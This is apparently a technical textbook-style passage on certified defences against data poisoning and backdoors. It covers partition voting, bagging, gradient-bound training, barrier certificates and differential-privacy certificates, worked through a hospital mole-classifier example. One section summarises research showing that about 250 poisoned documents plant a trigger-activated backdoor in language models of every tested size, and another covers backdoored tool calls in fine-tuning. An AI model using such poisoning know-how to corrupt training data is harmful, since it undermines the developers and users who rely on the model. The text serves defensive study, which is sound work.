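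Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that 20 images per part are enough for an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts leave 50 images for each model, and the vote is correct on fewer than half of the test images even without an attack. The traffic signs come in 43 classes, but their training set has only 39,209 images, fewer than either of the other two datasets. These results therefore don't show how well the method works on large datasets.

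Training takes little computation because each model uses only a small share of the data. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. The main computational burden is at prediction, because every prediction requires running all the models.

The method also depends on how little data a model needs. If a model can't learn a task from fewer than m records, a dataset of N records yields at most N/m useful parts, and a vote among models trained on those parts tolerates at most about N/(2m) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do much better. If the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few records as possible, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

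### Overlapping parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets a better bound by letting each record influence several models. The method splits the data into k × d parts and trains k × d models, each on d of these parts. With k = 100 and d = 4, the hospital would train 400 models on about 100 photographs each, and every photograph would influence four models.

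A false record can then change four votes out of 400, the same share as one in 100. But if two of those four models already vote "harmless", the attacker can gain only the other two votes, and the lead shrinks by half as much. The certificate adds up the possible damage from the most vulnerable small parts, because an attacker would aim at those. The table compares certified accuracies for the two methods.

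| Data and k | Insertions or deletions | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite aggregation | Models in finite aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.97% | 38,400 |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 400 | 61.78% | 64.34% | 38,400 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 3 | 63.15% | 65.40% | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 4,000 |
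| CIFAR-10, 250 | 50 | 13.55% | 15.79% | 4,000 |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 10 | 74.15% | 76.26% | 1,600 |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 24 | 14.27% | 17.61% | 1,600 |

The gains are at most four percentage points and require 16 or 32 times as many models. With either method, ten poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 (0.02%) lower certified accuracy to about 20 points below the ordinary accuracy of 70%.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of false records for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many predictions a single set can change. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of calculation raises the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.85% to 68.79%, with one false record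 and 50 parts.

### Random samples

Bagging is a much older method that trains each model on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also resists poisoning, because when only a few records in the dataset are false, most samples contain none of them.

Suppose the hospital draws samples of 100 from its 10,000 records and an attacker replaces 28 of the records. A sample misses all 28 with probability (1 − 28/10,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 76%, so about 24% of the models train on at least one replaced record. At worst, all of these models switch from "refer" to "harmless". This reduces the lead of "refer" by 49 percentage points, just less than its original lead of 50 points (70% to 20%). With the same vote shares, bagging therefore tolerates 28 replacements, compared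 with 12 for Deep Partition Aggregation.

However, those shares are defined over all possible samples, and the hospital can only estimate them from the models it trains. With 1,000 models and a failure probability of 0.001, the guarantee falls to about 22 replacements. Wang and colleagues add that, as with randomized smoothing, the risk of issuing at least one false certificate grows as the hospital certifies more photographs.

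Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST images against changes to 100 records, using 1,000 models trained on 100 records each. They report that an earlier certificate derived from differential privacy had a certified accuracy of zero against the same attack, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. On CIFAR-10, partitioning does better than bagging. With 10 false records, Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of over 46% for partitioning and less than 40% for bagging and a similar method. With 20 false records, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%.

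### Attacks on labels alone

Sometimes the hospital can trust its photographs but not the people who label them. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld and colleagues apply the idea of noisy copies to this case. In principle, they train many models, each on a copy of the data in which every label has a fixed probability of being changed at random, and take a vote. Because they use linear classifiers, they can calculate the outcome of the vote exactly without training all these models, so the certificate has no sampling error.

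Levine and Feizi adapted partitioning to the same threat. One network learns to extract useful features from all the images without their labels, which is safe because the attacker can't alter the images. Each model then learns only from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, compared with 44.52% when each model learned only from its own 50 images. For half of the test images, the vote was certified to stay correct with up to 392 changed labels. Levine and Feizi report 175 for Rosenfeld's method.

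| Method | What the attacker may do | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Insert or delete records (a replacement counts as two changes) | Certain | k models, each trained on 1/k of the data |
| Finite aggregation | The same | Certain | d times as many models of the same kind |
| Bagging | Insert, delete or replace records (a replacement counts as one change) | Statistical, with a stated failure probability | Often 1,000 models or more, trained on random samples |
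| Label-noise smoothing | Change labels | Certain | An exact calculation, but only for linear classifiers |
| Partitioning with shared features | Change labels | Certain | One feature network and k small models |

### Counting the changes each model withstands

All these voting methods pessimistically assume that one false record in a model's training data gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a calculation. For every model and every rival label, they compute how many training labels an attacker would have to change to switch the model's vote to that rival. They then find the combination of switches that would give a rival the lead with the fewest changed labels.

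In the hospital's vote of 70 to 20, the attacker has to switch 26 votes. If switching any model's vote takes three changed labels, the attacker needs 78 changes, so the certificate covers up to 77 changed labels instead of 25.

This weakens the case for using many parts. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified the median correctly classified image against 219 changed labels with 10 parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. With so little data in each part, a single changed label can switch a model's vote, and the calculation no longer improves on the simple bound. (The 392 above isn't comparable, since Levine and Feizi used different models and took the median over all test images.) A single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, which is twice the maximum for a vote among 1,000 models under the simple bound.

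The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training reduces to a simpler mathematical problem. A very wide real network behaves similarly, but the certificate doesn't strictly apply to it. Certificates also exist for training ordinary networks, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found them much looser.

Partitioning is also harder when records are linked, as in a social network. An attacker may then change both labels and links, and splitting the data removes many of the links that the models need. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a practical limit of about ten parts for such data, which leaves hardly any certified accuracy against even one false label or link.

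### What 250 documents mean for language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, gives an idea of how many false records a certificate for a language model would have to cover. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally used more text for the larger ones. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained each configuration with three random seeds. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

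The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. As in the study's fine-tuning experiments, more clean data did not weaken the attack.

The gibberish this backdoor produces is easy to measure but not very dangerous, and the researchers don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

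To tolerate 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of 500 votes. This takes at least 500 models if they all agree, and 1,000 if the vote splits 70% to 20%. The largest models in the study were trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about a fifth the size of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training 500 models with 13 billion parameters each on the same shares would take roughly as much compute as training one on all the data, but each would see far too little text for its size, and producing a single token would require running all 500.

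An attacker may also control many more than 250 documents. The study cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. A limit on the number of records protects little against one contributor who can submit thousands, unless the assignment rule puts everything from the same source into one part.

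The simple bound is probably far too pessimistic here, though. It treats a model as lost if its part contains one false document, whereas 100 weren't enough in the study. If this also held for the models in a vote of five, an attacker would have to place more than 100 false documents in each of three parts. But the study tested only particular attacks, and a better attack might need fewer. Splitting the data among a few models could therefore be a useful precaution, but it wouldn't provide a certificate for 250 documents.

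Certificates are more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and each model already handles language well. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tune one copy of a model on each part of the data and let the copies vote on every token. A certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same, so a guarantee for a whole sentence has to account for changes to any of them.

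They also distinguish changing an answer from producing a particular harmful one. Suppose 45 of 100 models vote for an agent to open a search tool, 40 vote for it to open a calendar and 15 vote for it to make a payment. Three false records can change the choice from search to calendar. Making payment win takes 19, because it has to overtake both of the other options, and the vote is then 33, 33 and 34. The certificate against an unwanted payment therefore covers 18 false records, while the certificate against any change of answer covers only two.

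Ghitu and Wicker certify tool calls in this second sense against changes to up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every copy has to run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of the network makes this faster but weakens the guarantee. The certificate also covers only the data that the developer splits. If all the copies start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor from its pretraining data can affect every vote.

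## Bounding every model that corrupted training could produce

Voting limits how many models a false record can influence, but the hospital has to train and run every model. It could instead train one model as usual and also calculate a set that contains every value the parameters could have taken if an attacker had changed the data within permitted limits. If every model in this set labels a photograph "refer", no permitted change could have altered that label.

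Bound propagation for a changed image computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To bound the effect of corrupted training, a similar calculation starts from the known initial parameters and computes a new range for every parameter after each training update. The resulting set may include values that no attack could produce, which makes the certificate weaker but still valid.

### Two updates of a model with one parameter

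Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every mole is θ mm wide. It is trained on four measured widths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient for a mole of width y is θ − y. Each update averages the gradient over all four records and uses a step size of 0.5, so it replaces θ with θ − 0.5(θ − m), where m is the average width. Without an attack, m is 5, and θ moves from 0 to 2.5, then 3.75, and on towards 5.

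Suppose an attacker may change one of the four widths by up to 2 mm, so m can lie anywhere in [4.5, 5.5].

1. In the first update θ is 0, so the gradient lies in [−5.5, −4.5]. Subtracting half of it puts θ in [2.25, 2.75].
2. In the second update the gradient is a value from [2.25, 2.75] minus a value from [4.5, 5.5], so it lies in [−3.25, −1.75]. Subtracting half of it puts θ in [3.125, 4.375].

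The true range after two updates is [3.375, 4.125], because θ then equals 0.75m. The interval is too wide because its lower end combines an old θ of 2.25 with a gradient computed at θ = 2.75, although both come from the same model. The error grows with every update:

| Updates | Width of the interval | Width of the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 1.25 mm | 0.75 mm |
| 3 | 2.4 mm | 0.88 mm |
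| 10 | 56.7 mm | 1.0 mm |

In this example, writing the update as 0.5θ + 0.5m would remove the error, because θ then occurs only once. In a neural network, the parameters affect the gradient through every layer, so the update can't be simplified this way.

An earlier tool, Antidote (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020), applied the same idea to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If up to n training records may be false, Antidote accounts for every dataset that results from deleting up to n records. While building the tree, it keeps every question that could be the best choice for at least one of these datasets. Suppose the questions lead a photograph to a group of 60 "refer" and 40 "harmless" records, and n is 10. At worst, all ten false records are among the 60. Deleting them leaves 50 "refer" records and 40 "harmless" ones, so the answer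 is still "refer". Building a shallow tree takes only a few such steps, whereas training a neural network may take thousands of updates.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which computes parameter ranges for any model trained by gradient descent. In 2025 Sosnin and colleagues extended it to deleted records and to privacy. Each update has four steps:

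1. For every record in the batch, compute limits on each neuron, given the current range of every weight. A neuron's inputs may be uncertain as well as its weights, so the program often has to multiply one interval by another.
2. Work backwards through the network to compute limits on the record's gradient.
3. Combine these into limits on the average gradient of the batch, allowing for up to n altered records.
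4. Multiply the result by the step size and subtract it from the current range of each parameter.

The threat model determines how step 3 works. The table applies three threat models to the four moles, with n = 1 and θ starting at 0.

| The attacker may | Average gradient | θ after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Change one width by up to 2 mm | −5.5 to −4.5 | 2.25 to 2.75 |
| Remove one record | −6 to −4 | 2 to 3 |
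| Replace one record with anything | −4.75 to −1.5 | 0.75 to 2.375 |

For removals, the program gets the lowest average by dropping the n largest gradients and the highest by dropping the n smallest. A replacement record could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to clip every gradient to the range from −κ to κ. The last row uses κ = 5. Clipping also changes training on clean data, so the first update now gives θ = 2 instead of 2.5.

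Two simplifications in step 3 keep the calculation fast but widen the ranges. First, the program assumes the worst n records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set of records for all of them. Second, it allows n altered records in every batch. The hospital still can't claim protection against more than n altered records in the whole dataset, because they might all fall into the same batch. If the attacker doesn't know the order of the data, a statistical argument can justify a larger number, but only with a probabilistic guarantee.

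With intervals, the method typically adds less than a twofold overhead to ordinary training. To certify the prediction for a photograph, the hospital computes the scores that the network could give the photograph with any parameters in the final ranges. If "refer" has the highest score for all of these parameters, the prediction is certified.

### Exact limits by optimisation

The same training run can also be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. On/off variables indicate which records the attacker altered and which ReLUs are active. Equations link the parameters before and after every update. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible final value of each parameter.

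Sosnin and colleagues compared this with intervals, using 128 points that form two crescents. Their classifier had ten parameters, training took 14 updates, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter ranges and the computing time.

| Method | One update at a time | All 14 updates together |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2 s) | – |
| Linear approximation | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
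| Exact mixed-integer program | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Most of the improvement comes from treating all the updates as one problem. Solving exactly for each update in turn still discards the links between parameters after every step, and the total width of the limits is 13 times as large. The limits from the full problem are as tight as possible, because retraining with each of the 128 labels flipped, one at a time, reached every one of them. Retraining is also the simpler way to get the answer for a single flip, but for ten flips it would mean trying about 2 × 10¹⁴ datasets.

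Even these limits failed to certify a few predictions that no flip could change, because the ten ranges form a box and some of its corners combine parameter values that never occur in the same model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this by including the test prediction in the same optimisation problem as the training run. The paper claims that its method is the first sound and complete one for training-time attacks. The solution also gives the most damaging attack.

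The size of the problem is the main obstacle. The exact formulation needs an on/off variable for every neuron, for every record in a batch, at every update. For a hospital's neural network with 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 100 photographs, that makes ten million variables.

### Experiments with intervals

For larger tasks, Sosnin and colleagues used only intervals. In one experiment, they predicted household electricity use from about two million records, using a network of 50 hidden neurons and batches of 10,000. The limits on the error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly change every record in a batch. The limits were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, because a fixed number of altered records has less influence in a larger batch.

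The most useful comparison is on handwritten digits with flipped labels. Abstract Gradient Training used a linear classifier on 32 features and computed its certificates in a few seconds. Deep Partition Aggregation took about 20 hours to train its 3,000 models, but it certified more images than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels tested. Abstract Gradient Training did better than label-noise smoothing only when few labels were flipped. It isn't the strongest defence, but it suits a developer who can't train many models or doesn't want to change how predictions work.

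A medical experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. The model first learned to tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of abnormal scan. The researchers then retrained its last layer with scans of a third kind, drusen (deposits under the retina), some of which an attacker might have altered. Each batch contained 3,000 of these scans. If 600 of their labels could be wrong, the certified accuracy was no higher than the accuracy before retraining. If the attacker could change only the pixels, about 500 scans with changes of just over 0.02 had the same effect. Beyond these limits, a hospital that wants a guaranteed level of accuracy would do better without the new scans.

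### Deleted records and private answers

Suppose some patients withdraw consent and the hospital has to delete their photographs. Retraining after every request would take a lot of computing. Instead, the hospital could train once with the removal threat model and n = 20, then check each new prediction against the resulting parameter set. If a prediction is certified, retraining would not change it, whichever 20 photographs were removed. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay in use until the number of requests reaches the limit.

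This protects only the certified answers. The stored parameters still depend on the deleted photographs, so someone who obtains a copy of the model may learn something about them. The hospital would also have to withhold any answer it can't certify, or retrain the model.

The parameter set can also reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. Instead of training the model privately, the hospital can add noise to each answer. Suppose the model returns 1 for "refer" and 0 for "harmless", and the program publishes "refer" if the answer plus noise exceeds 0.5. The standard method must allow for the worst possible dataset, in which a single record decides the answer. At ε = 2, its noise reverses 18% of answers.

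If the parameter set shows that replacing any 15 records wouldn't change the answer, much less noise is enough. The noise still can't drop to zero, because whether an answer is stable depends on the private data, and a sudden drop could reveal one patient's record. Smooth sensitivity prevents this by letting the noise shrink only gradually. For an answer that is stable under n replacements, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn), where β can be at most ε/6. The program draws noise from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) with scale 6e^(−βn)/ε. For ε = 2 and n = 15, the scale is 0.02 and the noise reverses about 1.3% of answers. At the same ε, this noise would reverse more answers than the standard noise if n were below 7.

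In tests on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, this method was nearly as accurate as predictions without noise, at values of ε up to ten times smaller than standard noise needed for similar accuracy. However, every published answer adds to the total ε, which doesn't happen with a model trained with DP-SGD.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same parameter sets to derive limits on how well a model will do on new data, based on how much its loss could change if some training records had been different.

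### One training run at a time

Most of these experiments involve very little training. The digit classifier took three updates, each using all 60,000 images. The film-review model also took three. It is a network of about 77,000 parameters that reads the output of GPT-2, whose own parameters stay fixed. VaultGemma, by comparison, has a billion parameters and took 100,000 updates. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data, as the example of the moles would suggest. Such guarantees are also harder to obtain for multi-class classification because the interval limits for its usual loss are loose.

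Each certificate also assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the data. This hardly matters for deleted records, since the hospital can choose how it would retrain, but it is more restrictive for poisoning. If the hospital retrains from a new random start, the old certificate doesn't apply to the new model, which may be less robust. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker whose insertions move later records into different batches. Abstract Gradient Training can cover several starting points or orders, but this takes more computation and gives looser limits.

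### Barrier certificates

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, avoid tracking a range through every update. They borrow a method from control engineering and treat training as a dynamical system: the parameters are its state, and each batch of data pushes it to the next state. They then look for a function B, called a barrier certificate, that meets three conditions:

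1. B(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible set of starting parameters.
2. B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ, meaning one whose test accuracy is too far below that of a cleanly trained model.
3. If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after the next update, for every permitted change to the data.

Together these conditions imply that training can never reach an unsafe model. In the mole example, suppose any θ above 6 is unsafe. The function B(θ) = θ − 5.5 meets all three conditions, because each update moves θ halfway towards an average that can't exceed 5.5. This proves safety for any number of updates, whereas the upper end of the interval passes 6 at the fourth update.

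Nobody can write down such a function for a network with millions of parameters, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as B. They train the original model between 1,500 and 5,000 times on data poisoned to different degrees and adjust B until it meets the conditions on all the resulting parameters. They then test B on a fresh sample of training runs. If more than a share ε of all runs violated a condition, the chance of seeing no violation in k fresh runs would be at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With 1,800 runs and ε = 0.0051, this chance is about 1 in 10,000. (This ε has nothing to do with privacy.)

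The table shows some of the results. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The "observed limit" is the largest change at which the poisoned models in the first sample still reached the stated accuracy.

| Data and network | Share of images altered | Accuracy | Certified change | Observed limit | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 90% | 0.13 (ℓ∞) | 0.14 | 0.005 |
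| SVHN, ResNet | 90% | 75% | 0.92 (ℓ2) | 1.21 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.52 (ℓ2) | 0.61 | 0.015 |

The ResNets have about 11 million parameters, far more than any model in the Abstract Gradient Training experiments. The method also allows random starting parameters, and its guarantee applies to accuracy on the whole test set rather than to single predictions. The guarantee doesn't cover altered labels.

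The proof by Taheri and colleagues covers all but a share ε of poisoning scenarios drawn from a probability distribution, although they describe the guarantee as worst-case. In the experiments, the training-time scenarios come from three known kinds of attack. A real attacker doesn't draw attacks at random and may find one that this distribution almost never produces. The result is therefore closer to a thorough test against known attacks than to a certificate for every change within the radius. On SVHN at 60% accuracy, the reported radius is 0.11 for the barrier method and 0.07 for RAB, an earlier defence based on randomized smoothing, but the two aren't directly comparable because a smoothing certificate covers every change within its radius.

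Another difficulty is that whether a model counts as unsafe depends on the stage of training. An untrained network guesses at random, but the proof counts its parameters as safe because a clean model would be no better at that stage. The same parameters would be unsafe at the end of training. B depends only on the parameters θ, so it can't be at most 0 in the first case and above 0 in the second. A function that also depended on the number of updates could distinguish the two cases.

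A successor, *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026), treats training as random and certifies with a stated probability that the final parameters are safe. It still relies on sampled scenarios, so its guarantee also depends on how well the sampled attacks represent those the hospital will face.

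## Composing guarantees for training and use

The certificates described so far cover changes to either the training data or the input and assume that the other stays fixed. A backdoor attack changes both, so a proof against it has to add up the effects of the two changes. Differential privacy already supplies the mathematics, because privacy accounting adds up the effects of successive random steps. It also gives robustness, because a change to the training data or the input that barely alters the probability of each answer can't overturn a clear majority.

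### From pixels to patients

PixelDP, the method Lecuyer and colleagues used to certify an ImageNet classifier in 2019, applies the definition of differential privacy to a single image, treating the image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if they are within a chosen distance of each other. The classifier adds enough noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, to satisfy the definition with some ε and δ for every pair of neighbours.

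Suppose the noisy classifier answers "refer" with probability p₁ and its most likely other label has probability p₂. After any permitted change, the definition guarantees that

- "refer" still has a probability of at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ), and
- the other label has a probability of at most e^ε·p₂ + δ.

"Refer" keeps its lead if the first number is larger than the second, which means

p₁ > e^(2ε)·p₂ + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

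The hospital can apply the same argument to private training, with patients' records in place of pixels. If one record can change probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, then k records can change them by at most a factor of e^(kε). With δ = 0, the condition for k records is therefore p₁ > e^(2kε)·p₂.

Suppose private training produces a model that labels a photograph "refer" with probability 0.95 and "harmless" with probability 0.05. The ratio is 19, so kε must stay below ½ ln 19, or about 1.47. This certifies the prediction against one added or deleted record at ε = 1 and against 14 at ε = 0.1.

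Researchers had already used differential privacy to limit the average damage from poisoning. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first to use differential privacy to certify single predictions against poisoning. Their proof holds for several variants of differential privacy and covers attacks that add, delete or modify records.

### Probabilities over training runs

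The 0.95 in this example is the share of training runs, each with fresh noise and fresh batches, that would produce a model that outputs "refer", not the confidence of one model. The hospital can't measure this share from a single model, so it has to train many and count their outputs.

If 950 of 1,000 models output "refer", the lower limit on the true share is about 0.92 at a failure probability of 0.001. At ε = 0.1, the certificate then drops from 14 records to 12. Every new photograph has to pass through all 1,000 models. Liu and colleagues note that the training runs are independent and can be done in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computing. That much computing may be acceptable for a small mole classifier, but it is not feasible for VaultGemma, which needed 2,048 chips for one run.

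The certificate also doesn't make the collection of models private, because the ε in the condition describes only one run. If the hospital releases 1,000 models with ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total of ε = 100, which is too large to give patients meaningful protection. A hospital that wants both guarantees has to calculate them separately, and the vote that makes the certificate possible weakens the privacy guarantee.

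### Why two separate certificates do not cover a backdoor

We write f(D, x) for the output of training on D and then classifying x. A poisoning certificate covers changes to the training data, f(D′, x), and an input certificate covers changes to the input, f(D, x′), but a backdoor attacker can change both, which gives f(D′, x′).

Changes to the training data and to the photograph can each reduce the same majority. Suppose the hospital has 100 models trained on separate parts of the data, adds noise to each photograph and gets "refer" in 95% of the votes. Changing 30 of the parts leaves "refer" with at least 65%. Changing the photograph by a distance equal to the standard deviation σ of the noise leaves it with at least 74%. Each certificate holds by itself, but an attacker who makes both changes could reduce the share to 48%.

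Two certificates can be chained if one of them holds throughout the set that the other covers. PECAN (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) does this for partitioned data. For each model, a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to the photograph alters the model's vote. Suppose 95 of 100 models vote "refer" and the verifier succeeds for 80 of them. The hospital counts the other 20 as votes for the attacker. Each false record can change at most one of the 80 votes, so after 29 false records "refer" still leads by 51 to 49. This guarantee has no sampling error, but every photograph requires 100 verifications, and the networks must be small enough for a verifier to handle.

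Bound propagation can also cover both changes by combining ranges for the parameters with ranges for the pixels. FullCert, which Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz published in 2024, takes this approach. The difficulty is that the parameter ranges widen with every training update.

### Privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) treats training and classification as one random procedure. Its method improves on the condition above by using the full relationship between ε and δ.

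The condition wastes a lot of information. At ε = 0.1 and k = 14, it guarantees that "refer" has a probability of at least 0.234 and "harmless" at most 0.203. But with only two labels, the probabilities must add up to 1, so "refer" must have at least 0.797. Using this fact alone raises the certificate from 14 records to 23.

A second loss comes from describing the noise with a single pair of ε and δ. Any random procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a smaller δ for a larger ε. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, including negative values. It contains everything needed to find the lowest probability that an answer can fall to. Saxena and colleagues certify a prediction if

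max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum is over all values of ε. The first term is the lowest probability that the winning label can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability of getting any label other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead.

The hospital's earlier DP-SGD run, with 1,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4 and a sampling probability of 0.01, had a guarantee of ε of about 0.3 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table is based on the assumption that 95% of such runs would produce a model that outputs "refer".

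| Calculation for the same training runs | Added or deleted records covered |
|---|---|
| Separate limits for the two labels, one pair of ε and δ | 4 |
| The same pair, with probabilities adding up to 1 | 7 |
| The whole privacy profile | about 20 |

The last row uses an approximation that Saxena and colleagues found close when the noise multiplier is large compared with the sampling probability. Under this approximation, the whole run behaves like adding Gaussian noise once, and one record shifts the result by about 0.08 standard deviations. A 95% majority remains a majority for total shifts of up to 1.64 standard deviations, the same as for noise on an image.

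PixelDP's bound was loose in the same way. With Gaussian noise and a probability of 0.95, its published condition gives a certified radius of at most about 0.49σ, whereas the exact calculation by Cohen and colleagues gives 1.64σ.

Profiles are also easy to combine. For each possible outcome of a random step, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability before the attack to its probability after the attack. When steps use independent noise, their losses add up. An accountant can therefore compute the distribution of the total loss numerically, even if the steps use different kinds of noise. Noise on the photograph is one more step after the last training update. Saxena and colleagues use the accountant in Google's differential privacy library for this calculation.

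### A mistake in the earlier group analysis

Liu and colleagues reported certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones. They achieved this partly through a theorem on how the privacy loss of DP-SGD grows when an attacker controls r records instead of one. The theorem accounts for the higher chance that at least one of the attacker's records enters a batch, which rises from q for one record to 1 − (1 − q)ʳ for r records.

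Saxena and colleagues found that the theorem overlooks a second effect. Clipping limits each record's gradient to length C, but if all r records enter the same batch, they can shift the sum by rC, whereas the proof assumed a shift of at most C. The corrected version divides the noise multiplier σ by r. Published radii that rely on the original theorem therefore lack a valid proof, though attacks within those radii would not necessarily succeed.

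The correction is safe but pessimistic. Suppose the attacker controls ten records and each enters a batch with probability 0.01. Then 90.4% of batches contain none of these records, 9.1% contain exactly one, and only 0.4% contain two or more. The corrected theorem treats every batch with at least one of these records as if it contained all ten. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by giving each possible number of attacker records in a batch its own probability and shift.

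The certification method also checks each mixture of additions and deletions separately. An attacker with 100 changes might make 60 additions and 40 deletions, but has to choose one mixture. Taking the worst value of the privacy profile at every ε across all 101 mixtures would allow for an attacker who could switch between them. Separate checks give a stronger certificate but take more computation as the number of changes grows. The resulting guarantee for DP-SGD is the best possible for a proof that uses only the vote shares and no other information about the network.

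### Partitions with a noisy photograph

For models trained on separate parts of the data, the combined guarantee has a simple formula. Suppose there are N parts, the attacker changes R of them, and "refer" has probability p when the hospital picks a random model and random noise for the photograph. After both attacks, the probability of "refer" is at least

(1 − R/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − r/σ),

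where r is the ℓ2 size of the change to the photograph. (The formula applies as long as 1 − p is less than 1 − R/N.)

With N = 100, p = 0.95, R = 30 and r = σ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The attacker controls 30 models completely, so they contribute nothing to "refer".
2. In the worst case, all the votes against "refer" came from the other 70 models. These votes were 5% of the total, or 7.1% of the votes of those 70 models, which leaves 92.9% for "refer".
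3. The change to the photograph lowers this 92.9% to 67.9% at worst, as in ordinary randomized smoothing.
4. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.679, or about 0.48. "Refer" could lose, so the prediction gets no certificate.

With R = 10, the same steps give 0.65, and the prediction is safe.

| Parts changed | Photograph unchanged | Changed by σ/2 | Changed by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
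| 10 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

For a change of σ, the largest certified R is 27. If the photograph stays the same, the formula reduces to counting votes, as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

Since a replaced photograph can affect two parts, ten replacements can require R = 20, for which the guaranteed probability is 0.56.

As with partitioning alone, the hospital can use the certificate even if its data are already poisoned. The certificate now also covers a trigger already in the photograph, provided the poisoning and the trigger are both within the limits.

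The certificate covers only small changes to the photograph, though. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels on mid-grey skin changes nine pixels by 0.5 each, an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. With noise of σ = 0.5, that distance is 3σ. Even without poisoning, a 95% majority certifies changes only up to 1.64σ, which would cover a faint mark but not the square.

### Results for the combined method

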